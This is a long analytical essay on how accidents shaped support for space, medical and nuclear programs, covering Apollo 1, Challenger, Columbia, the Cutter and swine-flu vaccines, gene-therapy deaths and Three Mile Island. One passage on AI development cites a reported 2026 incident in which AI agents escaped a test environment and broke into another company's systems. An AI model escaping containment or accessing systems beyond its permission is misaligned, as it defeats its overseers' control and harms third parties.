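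Congress largely spared Apollo when it cut NASA's budget. For the 1968 budget year, it gave the agency $511 million less than the President had requested, a cut of about a tenth, but took only $50 million of that from Apollo. Meanwhile, NASA raised its estimate of Apollo's total cost by $472 million, or 2%, mostly because of the delay. The Senate committee recommended continuing the program. Brooke and Percy added that landing after 1969 would be no disaster if the extra time made the flights safer, so even some supporters of the goal did not think meeting the deadline was worth more deaths.

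### *Challenger* and routine spaceflight

By contrast, NASA had promised that the Shuttle would make spaceflight ordinary. According to the Federation of American Scientists, NASA forecast 30 to 48 flights a year in the early 1970s, and the Carter administration later planned to phase out the country's other rockets, leaving only the Shuttle. It would carry commercial and military satellites and scientific equipment. Christa McAuliffe, a high-school teacher from New Hampshire, was aboard *Challenger* to give lessons from orbit. In practice, the Shuttle never flew more than nine times in a year.

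An accident does more harm to a promise of routine flight than to a promise of exploration, because people expect explorers to face danger. President Ronald Reagan seems to have understood this. In a televised address on the evening of the Challenger accident, he gave the Shuttle a nobler purpose than routine flight by telling the schoolchildren who had watched the launch that painful things like this were part of exploration and discovery. He also promised more flights, more civilians and more teachers in space.

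Most Americans still supported the program after the accident. In March 1986, 80% wanted the Shuttle to continue and 17% did not, according to Gallup's *Americans Want Space Shuttle Program to Go On* (2003). The share who wanted to cut or end spending on space fell from 28% in 1984 to 19% just after the accident. NASA's annual spending rose from about $7 billion in 1986 to about $11 billion in 1989, partly to pay for a replacement shuttle, *Endeavour*, and a planned space station.

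This time an outside commission ran the inquiry instead of NASA. NASA's acting head and the White House decided on this by phone on the night of the accident, according to NASA's history of the recovery. The commission, appointed by the President and led by former secretary of state William Rogers, reported in June. It found that a rubber seal in one of the booster rockets had failed in the cold and that NASA's process for deciding to launch was flawed.

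The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, added an appendix on how NASA estimated risk. Managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers said it was closer to 1 in 100. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one. Over the whole program, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

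The Shuttle returned with redesigned boosters and fewer uses. In August 1986 Reagan stopped it from launching commercial satellites, and most military satellites moved to ordinary rockets. NASA also cancelled a plan to carry a rocket stage full of liquid hydrogen in the cargo bay. McAuliffe's backup, Barbara Morgan, did not fly until 2007, when she went as a professional astronaut. These changes put *Challenger* at step four of the scale, restriction to some uses. The accident was not their only cause, since the Federation of American Scientists noted that the Reagan administration had already begun to bring back other rockets.

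### How a warning becomes normal

Engineers had known for years that the seals, called O-rings, were a problem. Hot gas had eroded them on earlier flights, which was not supposed to happen. But the Shuttle had returned safely each time, so engineers and managers studied the damage, decided it was acceptable and flew again. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. People break a safety norm, nothing terrible happens, and after enough repetition the practice seems normal to them. This can happen without anyone being reckless or dishonest, and the managers who approved the launch believed it was safe.

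On the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued for a delay because of the cold. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that the objections failed partly because the burden of proof had shifted. NASA had once required engineers to show that a flight was safe, but the Thiokol engineers had to show that this one was unsafe.

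Past success was also weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. The Shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, but even if the chance of disaster on each flight had been 1 in 50, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would have been 0.98²⁴, or about 62%. The record therefore gave little reason to prefer the managers' estimate over the engineers', or the reverse.

The Shuttle's purpose contributed to the pressure to launch. A program that exists to provide routine access to space has to fly often, so every postponement is evidence that it is failing. Apollo's deadline added similar pressure. A stated purpose can therefore make an accident more likely as well as easier to forgive.

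Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies are drifting in the same way, through four mechanisms. The first is production pressure. Companies compete with one another, and the United States competes with China, so anyone who wants to delay a release has to justify the delay. The second is false assurance. When models pass their tests and cause no disaster after release, people take this as proof that the tests and the next model are sound. The third is structural secrecy, in which the ordinary division of labor keeps safety researchers' findings from the people who decide on a release. Fourth, independent oversight erodes when companies write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies.

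The argument about false assurance applies especially well to AI. Shuttle boosters changed little between flights, but a new AI model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked, so a safe record is an even poorer guide than it was for the shuttle. Barkett and colleagues recommend that companies produce new evidence of safety for each generation of models. They also cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's systems. By Vaughan's account, the danger would be greatest if developers came to expect such events and stopped investigating them.

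The case for drift is less well documented for AI companies than for NASA. Vaughan could study the agency's internal records, while Barkett and colleagues rely heavily on published policies and the public complaints of departing safety researchers. They chose their three historical cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and all three ended in disaster. They acknowledge that the cases show how drift works but not how often it ends badly. Many organizations may have relaxed a rule that really was too strict.

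### *Columbia* and the missing mission

By 2003 the Shuttle's main job was building the International Space Station, though *Columbia* was on a separate research flight. During launch, a piece of insulating foam fell from the fuel tank and punched a hole in the left wing. Hot gas entered the hole when the shuttle returned to the atmosphere 16 days later. Foam had fallen off on many earlier flights, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem, much as their predecessors had accepted eroded seals.

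People were less surprised than in 1986. The opinion researcher Jon Miller told WUSF (2011) that once people know spacecraft sometimes have catastrophes, another "becomes less of a shock". In Gallup's poll the next day, 71% said they had expected something like this to happen again sooner or later. But 82% wanted the Shuttle to continue, within two points of the share after *Challenger*, a difference too small to be meaningful in a one-day poll of 462 people.

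By June 2005, support for continuing had slipped to 74%, according to Gallup (2005), and the share of people with a great deal of confidence that NASA could prevent another such accident had fallen from 38% to 20%. In late 1999, 53% had rated NASA's work excellent or good. The day after the accident, 82% did so when the pollster asked them to look "beyond the tragedy". By September 2003, when the question did not include that phrase, the figure was 50%. Polls taken in the first days after a disaster probably measure sympathy as well as opinion.

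The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found in its *Report Volume I* (2003) that for three decades the country had given NASA no "compelling mission requiring human presence in space". Without such a mission, the board said, NASA had to bargain for money and ended up "straining to do too much with too little". The Shuttle's budget and workforce had shrunk by 40% while the space station absorbed NASA's funds in the 1990s, according to FlightGlobal's *The Columbia Shuttle disaster was a symptom*. The board listed the lack of an agreed national vision among the organizational causes of the accident, but it did not say that this lack made the deaths harder to accept.

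This explanation is only partly convincing, because a strong purpose can attract funding for safety but also makes people hurry. Apollo had a compelling mission and ample money, yet three astronauts died in a badly made spacecraft.

The board did not consider the Shuttle inherently unsafe and supported flying it again. But it wanted NASA to replace the Shuttle as soon as possible, and to recertify it at every level, starting with its materials, before flying it beyond 2010. In January 2004 President George W. Bush announced that the Shuttle would finish the space station and retire in 2010, and that astronauts would return to the Moon by 2020. He offered the new mission an extra $1 billion over five years and expected NASA to find another $11 billion in its existing budget. The total was very little for a goal on the scale of Apollo.

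*Discovery* lost foam again when it flew in July 2005, and NASA suspended launches for almost another year. The Shuttle then flew regularly until July 2011. The *Columbia* accident had led to its retirement, eight years and 22 flights later. The United States kept sending people into space, but for nearly nine years after the last Shuttle flight, its astronauts could reach orbit only on Russian spacecraft.

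### How much purpose explains

Purpose explains the public's first reaction poorly. Support for continuing was about 80% after both *Challenger* and *Columbia*, although Americans had heard a much grander account of the Shuttle's future before *Challenger* than before *Columbia*. Nobody asked the same question in 1967, but polls from those years show that the program was less popular, even though its goal was clearer. Money seems to matter more than purpose. In a 2003 survey, support for a new Moon program was 22 points lower when the question included the words "spending billions of dollars", according to KTVZ. Neither shuttle accident lowered support by nearly as much.

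Deaths may even give people a new reason to continue a program. The Senate committee wrote in 1968 that the most fitting memorial to the Apollo 1 crew would be the success of the program. Vice President Dick Cheney said much the same at the memorial service for *Columbia*'s crew in 2003. After such a speech, stopping would seem to waste the deaths, an effect also described in the research on war. This feeling would also explain why the share of Americans who called the Shuttle worthwhile peaked immediately after each disaster, as HuffPost reported.

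Purpose better explains what the government kept. In 1967 Congress protected the Moon landing and cut other space programs. After *Challenger*, Reagan took the Shuttle off jobs that ordinary rockets could do and kept it for those that needed a crew. After *Columbia*, Bush kept the Shuttle for as long as the space station needed it. In the last two cases, the decision depended at least as much on whether an alternative existed as on how inspiring the purpose was.

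Sunk cost, or money already spent that can't be recovered, is a serious rival explanation for Apollo's survival. By 1967 most of the development was under way, and stopping would have wasted it to avoid a 2% increase in total cost. Sunk cost also helps explain why the Shuttle survived until the space station was finished. But it cannot explain why the government then retired the Shuttle, on which it had spent far more than on Apollo.

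Jobs also offer a program limited protection, and seem more likely to delay its end than to prevent it. Mondale recalled that, as the Moon program wound down, NASA had enormous plants and perhaps thousands of employees with nothing to do, and that it pushed for another crewed program to occupy them. This gave the agency and its contractors a strong reason to resist a halt. But the government cut Apollo's workforce once astronauts had landed, and cut the Shuttle's in 2011.

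NASA's purpose in 1967 is hard to separate from its rivalry with the Soviet Union, because the leaders who mattered saw beating the Russians as the purpose. The Soviet program also had a fatal accident that April, when Vladimir Komarov died in the first crewed Soyuz spacecraft, and it did not fly another crew for 18 months. NASA could therefore pause for a long time without falling as far behind as it might have feared. By 2003 Russia, no longer a rival, was flying Americans to the space station, which made it easier to ground the Shuttle and later to retire it.

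All three crews had volunteered, so their consent cannot explain why the outcomes differed. It may well explain why all three programs flew again, since people accept much more risk when it is voluntary. But the crews were not fully informed of the risks. The Apollo 1 crew did not know that their rehearsal was dangerous. McAuliffe joined a program whose managers estimated the risk to be about a thousand times lower than its engineers did. Flight controllers told *Columbia*'s commander by email that the foam strike was no concern for reentry.

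## Medical programs with one purpose and different outcomes

NASA's purpose changed between its accidents, while the public's first reaction stayed much the same. Medicine allows the opposite comparison, because nearly all of its programs share one purpose, to prevent or cure disease. That purpose doesn't reliably protect them, since outcomes for four American programs that harmed people between 1955 and 2025 ranged from a brief pause to a permanent halt. The death toll doesn't explain the difference. A vaccine that killed ten people returned within weeks, while a trial in which one person died never resumed.

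### The Cutter incident, 1955

Polio was one of the most feared diseases of the 1950s. Most infections cause no symptoms, but some cause paralysis or death. Pictures of children in iron lungs, the machines that kept paralyzed patients breathing, filled parents with dread, according to *‘A matter of commonsense’*, a study of a British epidemic. In the United States, President Franklin Roosevelt, who was believed to have been paralyzed by polio, founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938, according to *Vaccines Through Centuries*. The foundation, later called the March of Dimes, collected small donations from millions of people and paid for much of Jonas Salk's work on a vaccine. When researchers announced in April 1955 that the vaccine worked, the government licensed it within hours, according to *‘Injections-While-You-Dance’*.

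Salk's vaccine consisted of poliovirus that manufacturers had killed with formaldehyde, but Cutter Laboratories in California failed to kill all of it. Within about ten days, doctors and nurses gave some 120,000 doses containing live virus, mostly to young schoolchildren, who then infected others at home. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* reports 164 cases of severe paralysis and 10 deaths among at least 220,000 people exposed, including 100,000 household contacts. *Vaccine Hesitancy* also reports 10 deaths but puts the number of people permanently disabled at about 200, perhaps because it includes milder paralysis.

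The vaccine was unusually easy to identify as the cause. Paralysis typically began in the injected arm, which is less common in natural polio. Idaho normally had about 11 cases between April and June. That year it had 88, and investigators traced 84 of them to the vaccine.

In 1954 a government scientist, Bernice Eddy, saw monkeys fall ill after she injected them with samples of Cutter's vaccine, but her superiors let the licensing go ahead. The government acted quickly once children fell ill. Cutter recalled its vaccine in late April 1955 at the government's request, and in early May the surgeon general, Leonard Scheele, suspended the whole program. Vaccination resumed in stages within weeks, after federal scientists had reviewed the other manufacturers' methods. The government also required stricter tests for live virus and enlarged the office that regulated vaccines.

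In *The Cutter Incident*, a review of Paul Offit's history of the affair, Treanor (2006) identifies several causes, including a virus-killing procedure that the manufacturers didn't fully understand. Such problems could be fixed, and other companies also made the vaccine, so polio vaccination returned under tighter rules, step three on the scale of outcomes. Cutter's own vaccine never came back. Reported US polio cases then fell from about 29,000 in 1955 to about 5,500 in 1957, which gave parents evidence that the program worked.

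The program survived although few of its victims had knowingly accepted the risk. Parents had agreed to a vaccine they believed was safe, and the household contacts hadn't agreed to anything. Starr's gap between public tolerance of voluntary and involuntary risks would suggest a much harsher reaction. Fear of polio, a fixable fault and a choice of manufacturers seem to have made up for the lack of consent.

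### The swine flu campaign, 1976

In February 1976, scientists identified a new influenza virus among army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. It resembled the 1918 pandemic virus and had infected more than 200 recruits, killing one. People under 50 had no antibodies to it. The Center for Disease Control (CDC) recommended making enough vaccine for the entire population, arguing in a memo that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". One member of the government's advisory committee on vaccines preferred to stockpile the vaccine and wait. President Gerald Ford chose immediate vaccination and announced it alongside Salk and Albert Sabin, the developers of the two polio vaccines.

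*Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) is the most detailed insider account. As CDC director, David Sencer recommended the campaign and lost his job over it, so the account is partly a defense, but he and Millar are frank about what went wrong.

The manufacturers caused the first serious problem by refusing to release the vaccine unless the government protected them against lawsuits, and the government gave in. Sencer and Millar think this persuaded people that something was wrong with the vaccine. The CDC had tried to prevent the problem in January, before the outbreak, by proposing a law to compensate anyone injured by a recommended vaccine. The surgeon general's office returned the proposal with a handwritten note, "This is not a problem."

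Vaccination began in October. Soon afterwards, three elderly people died after receiving their shots at the same clinic. Investigators found no link to the vaccine, but the news coverage was so sensational that the television anchor Walter Cronkite criticized it on air. Then doctors began to report cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. The syndrome also occurs without vaccination, so epidemiologists checked whether there were more cases than usual and concluded that there were.

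The extra risk to any one person was small. Vaccinated people were about 7.6 times as likely as others to develop the syndrome, or about ten extra cases per million vaccinations, according to *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination*. The campaign vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks, so it probably caused about 450 cases. Between 3% and 10% of patients with the syndrome die, which would mean roughly 14 to 45 deaths. By comparison, about one in 1,300 people exposed to Cutter's live virus developed severe paralysis.

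But the swine flu never spread beyond Fort Dix. Officials suspended the campaign on December 16, with no sign of the virus, and never resumed it. In February 1977 the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, dismissed Sencer and allowed high-risk people to receive a vaccine against that season's ordinary flu.

By a rough calculation, the original decision was easier to defend than its reputation suggests. The flu pandemic of 1968 killed about 100,000 Americans, or 500 per million. If vaccination prevented half the deaths in a similar pandemic, it would save 250 lives per million people vaccinated. Even at the highest estimate, Guillain-Barré syndrome caused by the vaccine would kill about one person per million. Vaccination would therefore be expected to save more lives than it took if the chance of a pandemic were above 1 in 250. Nobody knew the chance in March 1976, but few experts would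 have put it that low.

The calculation covers only deaths, and it doesn't show that vaccinating immediately was better than stockpiling. A stockpile would have avoided nearly all the harm if no pandemic came, at the risk of reacting too late if one did. Sencer and Millar say the decision deserves serious debate, but they still think it is better to overreact than underreact when lives are at stake.

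By December the public was judging the program by its visible results, which included paralyzed people but nobody whom the vaccine had saved. Even if vaccination had prevented an epidemic, the public would have seen the same thing. After an accident, the sponsors of a program against a hypothetical threat therefore can't easily show that it has done any good.

The CDC's thoroughness in looking for harm also helped end the program. The agency had set up a new surveillance system to detect side effects, which Sencer and Millar call the campaign's "Trojan horse". With weaker monitoring, the extra cases might have gone unnoticed for longer, so a program that lasts longer is not necessarily safer.

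Distrust of the government is a serious rival explanation for the different outcomes in 1955 and 1976. About three-quarters of Americans surveyed in 1958 said they trusted the federal government most of the time, but only about a third did in 1976, after Vietnam and Watergate. 1976 was also an election year, and photographs of Ford receiving the vaccine encouraged suspicion that the vaccination campaign was political. Nobody can tell how a more trusted government would have fared with the same vaccine if the pandemic had still not arrived.

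### Jesse Gelsinger's death, 1999

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 when he joined a gene therapy trial led by James Wilson at the University of Pennsylvania. He had a mild form of ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency, an inherited disorder in which the liver can't properly remove ammonia from the body. Diet and drugs controlled it. The trial was a phase 1 study, meant mainly to find a suitable dose, and he did not stand to gain much from it, according to *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important*. He volunteered to help others with the disease.

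On September 13, 1999, the researchers injected him with an adenovirus, a type of cold virus, modified to carry a working copy of the gene. He had a severe immune reaction and died four days later.

He was an adult who volunteered and signed a consent form, so on paper he had accepted the risk as clearly as any astronaut. But according to *Is Malaysia Ready for Human Gene Editing*, the researchers hadn't told him that earlier patients had suffered dangerous side effects or that three monkeys had died after similar injections. The virus had also been in storage for 25 months, which led the researchers to underestimate its strength.

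Financial interests made the omissions look worse. The family's lawsuit alleged that the university was to receive a stake in Genovo, the company sponsoring the research, and that doctors involved had substantial financial interests in the viruses they were testing. *Legal liabilities in research* explains that nobody told Gelsinger the extent of these interests before he enrolled. The university settled the case, so no court decided whether the interests had affected his treatment. An undisclosed interest can damage trust even if it had no effect, because outsiders cannot check whether it did.

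His father, Paul Gelsinger, did not blame the researchers at first. He turned against them as he learned what they had not disclosed. In 2001 he wrote, "All research subjects really want is to be able to trust the system," as quoted in *Why too much biomedical research is often undeserving of the public’s trust*. His change of mind is better evidence about consent than a comparison between programs, because only his knowledge of what the researchers had disclosed changed, while the death, the purpose and the person judging them stayed the same.

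The trial never resumed. In January 2000 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) suspended the other gene therapy trials at Wilson's institute. Elsewhere, trials continued under closer supervision, but progress was slow, and the FDA did not approve a gene therapy for an inherited disease until 2017. The death was only one cause of the delay. In 2002 and 2003, doctors in France reported that children had developed leukemia after a different gene therapy, and the FDA paused similar American trials. The early treatments also rarely worked. Researchers needed better ways to deliver genes, and many switched to adeno-associated viruses, a milder group.

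### The deaths after Sarepta's gene therapies, 2025

Elevidys, made by Sarepta Therapeutics for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, is one of the treatments that use such a virus. In this inherited disease, which mostly affects boys, a faulty gene deprives muscles of a protein they need. Boys with the disease usually have trouble walking by age five, need a wheelchair in their early teens, and often die in their twenties or thirties. A single infusion of Elevidys, which costs more than $3 million, gives muscles a gene for a shortened version of the protein.

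The evidence that it helped was disputed from the start. A senior FDA official overruled the agency's reviewers to approve it in 2023 and again in 2024, according to Steinbrook (2025), in *Outrage of the Month*. Steinbrook works for Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposed both approvals.

In early 2025, two teenage boys who could no longer walk died of liver failure after receiving Elevidys, Sarepta's gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Sarepta stopped supplying it to such patients in mid-June. A 51-year-old man then died of liver failure in a trial of another Sarepta therapy, which used the same type of virus to treat a different muscular dystrophy. Sarepta Therapeutics (2025) said that it had reported this death to the FDA on July 3. The public did not hear about it until mid-July.

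On July 18 the FDA stopped several of Sarepta's trials and asked the company to stop all shipments of Elevidys. Sarepta refused, saying that its data showed no new danger for patients who could walk. It then gave way and paused US shipments from the close of business on July 22, as BioSpace's *Lack of Transparency Tarnishes Sarepta’s Sheen as Patient Deaths Trigger FDA Battle* reported.

Many families objected to the pause. One parent, whose son had been scheduled for an infusion, started the petition *Overturn FDA's Ban on Elevidys Shipments* and wrote that families like theirs had "zero viable treatment options". The petition gathered only 1,872 signatures, but the families had influential allies, including the *Wall Street Journal*'s editorial page, the right-wing activist Laura Loomer and the former senator Rick Santorum. These allies directed much of their criticism at Vinay Prasad,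 the FDA official in charge of gene therapies.

On July 28, ten days after requesting the halt, the FDA said that Elevidys could be given again to boys who could walk. It said the death of an eight-year-old in Brazil was unrelated to the treatment. But Fierce Pharma's *FDA takes U-turn on Sarepta's Elevidys, backing Duchenne gene therapy again* pointed out that the FDA had requested the halt because of the other three deaths and offered no new finding about them. The agency also promised to keep listening to the patient community. Prasad left within two days, according to Bloomberg's *FDA’s Prasad Exits Following Political Backlash Over Sarepta* (2025), and returned in August.

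Steinbrook wrote that the FDA had "caved", and that "a gene therapy cannot be unsafe on Friday and safe on Monday." The timing supports this view, but there was also a medical argument for the reversal. More than 900 people with Duchenne had received Elevidys, and 760 of them could walk, according to The Medicine Maker's *What happened with Sarepta, Elevidys and Vinay Prasad*. Of the roughly 140 who could not, two had died, or about 1 in 70. If the risk had been the same for everyone, the chance of both deaths falling in the smaller group would have been about 1 in 40.

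The figures didn't show that the treatment was safe for boys who could walk. With no deaths among 760 patients, the true risk of death could still be as high as about 1 in 250. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on how well the treatment works, which was disputed. The political pressure may therefore have led to a defensible decision without the investigation that should have come first.

In November 2025 the FDA formally withdrew approval for patients who can't walk, added its most prominent type of warning, for liver failure, and ordered Sarepta to follow about 200 treated patients for at least a year. This is step four on the scale, restriction to some uses.

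In January 2026 Sarepta announced that treated boys in its main trial had done significantly better on several measures of movement after three years than patients outside the trial, according to Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy's *Sarepta Shares Topline Three-Year EMBARK Data for ELEVIDYS in Ambulatory Duchenne Patients* (2026). The result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a placebo comparison, which was no longer possible because the boys who first got a placebo had received Elevidys after a year.

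Sarepta is also trying to regain the use it lost. In March 2026, it began enrolling patients in a study of about 25 people who can't walk. The study adds sirolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system (Sarepta Therapeutics, *Sarepta Announces that Screening and Enrollment are Underway in ENDEAVOR Cohort 8*, 2026). The company expects the first full results in early 2027.

Elevidys kept a narrower approval, but its sales did not recover. Sarepta Therapeutics (2026) reported that the drug earned $98.1 million in the second quarter of 2026, less than half of its quarterly average for 2025. The company blamed the narrower approval for the fall. Fidler (2026) reported in *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO* that by July 2026 the company had lost most of its market value in two years.

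### When a medical purpose protects a program

| | Polio vaccine | Swine flu vaccine | Gelsinger's trial | Elevidys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Yearly epidemics | A possible pandemic | A rare disease, mild in his case | A fatal disease in known patients |
| Organized beneficiaries | Many | Almost none | Few | Many |
| Consent | From parents who thought it safe; none from contacts | Signed forms | Signed form, with known dangers left out | From families warned of liver injury, but not of deaths |
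| Outcome | 3, tighter rules | 5, halt | 5, halt; slower work in the field | 4, restricted uses |

The two programs that continued both targeted a visible disease and had organized beneficiaries. These factors are hard to separate, because a disease that frightens or kills many children also gives parents a reason to organize. Organization may still matter on its own, because a regulator that halts a treatment usually hears from experts and the company, and organized families can add the views of the people who would lose the treatment.

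Tolerance also depends on what the beneficiaries stand to lose. Stopping Gelsinger's trial took away a distant hope from patients who mostly had other treatments. Stopping Elevidys cancelled infusions that families had already booked, and some boys might have lost the ability to walk during a long pause. The swine flu campaign might have benefited any American, but nobody could say who, so nobody had much reason to defend it.

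However, organized beneficiaries have limited power. Boys with Duchenne who could no longer walk lost access, even though they had the same advocates as those who could and arguably a more urgent need. Pressure from families seems to have worked only where the known deaths were not a strong argument against access.

Consent explains the outcomes less well than one might expect. The swine flu campaign ended even though it used written consent forms, while the polio program survived after infecting people who had never consented. Consent seems to matter most when sponsors knew of a danger and hid it. Sponsors who did not know about a side effect look unlucky or careless, but if they hid it they look dishonest, and people then have reason to doubt their claims about the benefits too.

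A family waiting for treatment can consent to the risk only for its own child. Most of the families who campaigned for Elevidys hoped to benefit from it, and the boys who had died could no longer give an opinion. The dead boys' families had once made the same choice, so the two groups' interests overlapped. But the campaigners' willingness to accept the risk doesn't show that those families had known what they were agreeing to.

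## How distrust turned nuclear accidents into halts

Jesse Gelsinger's father turned against the gene therapy trial in which his son died only when he learned what the researchers had hidden. Nuclear power is a larger test of whether people react more to lost trust than to harm. The accident at Three Mile Island had no detectable effect on anyone's health, yet it changed American regulation and opinion for decades. Psychologists have two explanations for such reactions. People treat an accident as a signal of worse to come, and they lose trust faster than they regain it.

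### Accidents as signals

Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the societal impact of fatal accidents*, argued that no formula based only on the number of deaths could predict society's reaction to an accident, because people also consider what the accident implies about the future. A small reactor accident may suggest that the experts don't understand their own technology, while a train wreck can kill dozens without changing how people see trains. Some risk analysts had proposed a formula in which the societal impact of N deaths grows as N^α. If α is 2, one accident that kills 100 people counts as 10,000, which is a hundred times as bad as 100 separate accidents that kill one person each. Three Mile Island is an especially clear counterexample, because it killed no one and the formula would give it an impact of zero for any positive α.

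*Incorporating Structural Models Into Research on the Social Amplification of Risk* (Burns, Slovic and colleagues, 1993) tested the signal idea on 108 events, mostly from 1976 to 1987, ranging from plane crashes to contaminated food. Students at the University of Oregon read a very short summary of each event. They rated how much danger it implied for other people, how badly those in charge were managing such risks, and how far they would go to reduce those risks, for example by signing a petition. A panel of experts separately rated each event's political and economic impact.

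Three factors together explained 71% of the variation in how the students wanted to respond: the scale of the event (how many people and how large an area it exposed to harm), the danger of similar events in the future, and perceived mismanagement. The number of casualties had no significant direct effect. A road collision that killed five people scored 1.15 out of 8 for willingness to act, while a cancer-causing pesticide in flour and pancake mix scored 5.08. A company that recalled its own candy bars after finding salmonella got one of the best scores for management.

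In the model, an event one standard deviation larger in scale than average has a predicted societal impact 0.41 standard deviations above average. Of this, 0.11 comes through news coverage (0.35 × 0.32) and 0.22 through public response (0.44 × 0.50). The remaining 0.08 comes through fear of future accidents, which makes people respond more strongly (0.66 × 0.24 × 0.50).

The finding about casualties is tentative because the study had little chance to detect the effect of a large death toll. Few of the events killed many people, and even an airliner crash with 137 deaths scored only 4 on the nine-point casualty scale. The students also rated both mismanagement and willingness to act, and a general dislike of an event could have raised both ratings. Burns and colleagues warned that students' intentions may differ from what the public would do.

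### Why trust is slow to return

Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, gave students 45 invented news items about a nuclear plant in their community and asked how much each would change their trust in the plant's managers. Bad news generally had far more effect than good news. Students said that a cover-up of a safety problem would greatly reduce their trust, but that a year without reported problems would raise it only a little. The one positive item with a large effect described a board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal power to close the plant.

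Slovic called this the asymmetry principle. Good management consists mostly of preventing accidents, which nobody notices, while an accident or a lie is a definite event. People also tend to believe bad news more readily. Once they distrust an organization, they interpret its later conduct in light of that distrust, so even honest statements do little to restore trust.

The asymmetry can be rational. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful operator has a 1% chance of a serious accident each year and a careless one has a 10% chance, and that people initially think an operator is equally likely to be either. After one accident, they should lower the chance that it is careful from 50% to about 9%. A year without an accident should raise it only from 50% to about 52%. It would take about 24 accident-free years to undo the effect of one accident.

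Later studies found the same asymmetry, but with limits. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys, on nuclear power and the food supply, in which initial trust influenced how people responded to news, as did whether the news was good or bad. *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004) found that bad news outweighed good in a survey of 396 British people about genetically modified food. But many people in Britain already disliked such food, and bad news may convince them more because it confirms what they think. If so, an accident should do less damage to an organization that people trusted beforehand.

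### Five days at Three Mile Island

The accident began at 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, when pumps stopped supplying water to the plant's steam generators. The reactor shut itself down within seconds, but a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received a signal to close, and the operators took this to mean it had closed. Believing there was too much water in the system, they cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted, though nobody knew how much until years later.

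The contradictions began the same day. In the morning Pennsylvania's lieutenant governor, William Scranton, assured reporters everything was under control. At 4:30 p.m. he told them the situation was more complex than the plant's owner had led him to believe. "Metropolitan Edison has given you and us conflicting information," he said, according to Three Mile Island Alert's *Incident Chronology at TMI from NRC*. The company continued to play down the accident at a press conference on Thursday, and one of its spokesmen said there was no risk of a meltdown. On Friday an official of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) said one was possible.

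Also on Friday, NRC staff in Washington misunderstood a radiation reading taken directly above the plant and recommended an evacuation. Governor Richard Thornburgh first told people nearby to stay indoors, then advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. Well over 100,000 people left. Over the weekend, NRC experts disagreed publicly about whether a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor could explode. There wasn't enough oxygen for it to do so. The confusion eased only after President Jimmy Carter made one NRC official, Harold Denton, the main source of information about the reactor, and visited the plant on Sunday.

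Many Americans had just seen *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a near-meltdown and the power company that tries to conceal it, which had come out 12 days before the accident. Journalists repeatedly compared the accident to the film. It gave people a ready explanation for the contradictory statements, which was that the company was lying. In polls, consistent majorities accused Metropolitan Edison of concealing the danger, according to Resources' *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island*.

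Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, an outside body led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. It concluded that the public's right to information had not been well served, but it found no systematic attempt at a cover-up. Officials had often been wrong because they didn't understand what was happening. The public couldn't tell this from dishonesty at the time, and speaking confidently without knowing the facts is arguably a kind of dishonesty anyway.

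The commission also harshly criticized the NRC and the industry's attitudes. Members of both parties in Congress praised its report, and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader complained in *Assesment of J. Kemeny's Report from Pres. Commission on Accident at TMI* that the industry was relieved. But the public seems to have taken the report as more bad news.

### What the polls showed

The most often quoted figures come from a 1994 review of polls by the sociologists Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap. Before the accident, about 60% of Americans supported building more nuclear plants and 30% opposed it. Afterwards, about 45% were on each side. The 60% figure is at the high end of estimates of earlier support. Support was 48% in a 1976 poll by Cambridge Reports, according to HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, and 53% just before the accident.

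The even split was also brief. Resources reported that supporters' lead over opponents in the Harris poll fell from 26 percentage points to 1, then recovered to 19 by August. The lead disappeared again when Kemeny's commission published its findings in late October, and two polls that autumn found more opponents than supporters. By January 1980 the lead was back to 12 points. Opponents became a lasting majority only in the 1980s. Rosa's *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* later described a public that was ambivalent after Three Mile Island and firmly opposed after Chernobyl.

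The share of people who called reactors "not so safe" was only two points higher in the week after the accident than in October 1978. This small rise fits the signal idea poorly. Other answers fit it better, since between 50% and 75% of people, depending on the wording, refused to call the accident a freak event.

People cared a lot about whether someone was controlling the risk. Across 12 poll questions, opposition to new plants varied by 40 percentage points depending on how much assurance of safety the wording contained. At one extreme, at least two-thirds approved of a temporary moratorium until the safety questions were answered. At the other, only about a quarter objected to new licenses if the government insisted on better safety standards. Most people wanted conditions on nuclear power, and only 15–20% wanted to close every plant for good.

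### What distrust could stop

Weak demand and rising costs had already ended reactor orders before the accident, while supporters of nuclear power still outnumbered opponents two to one in the Harris poll. This is the strongest argument against blaming distrust for the industry's decline.

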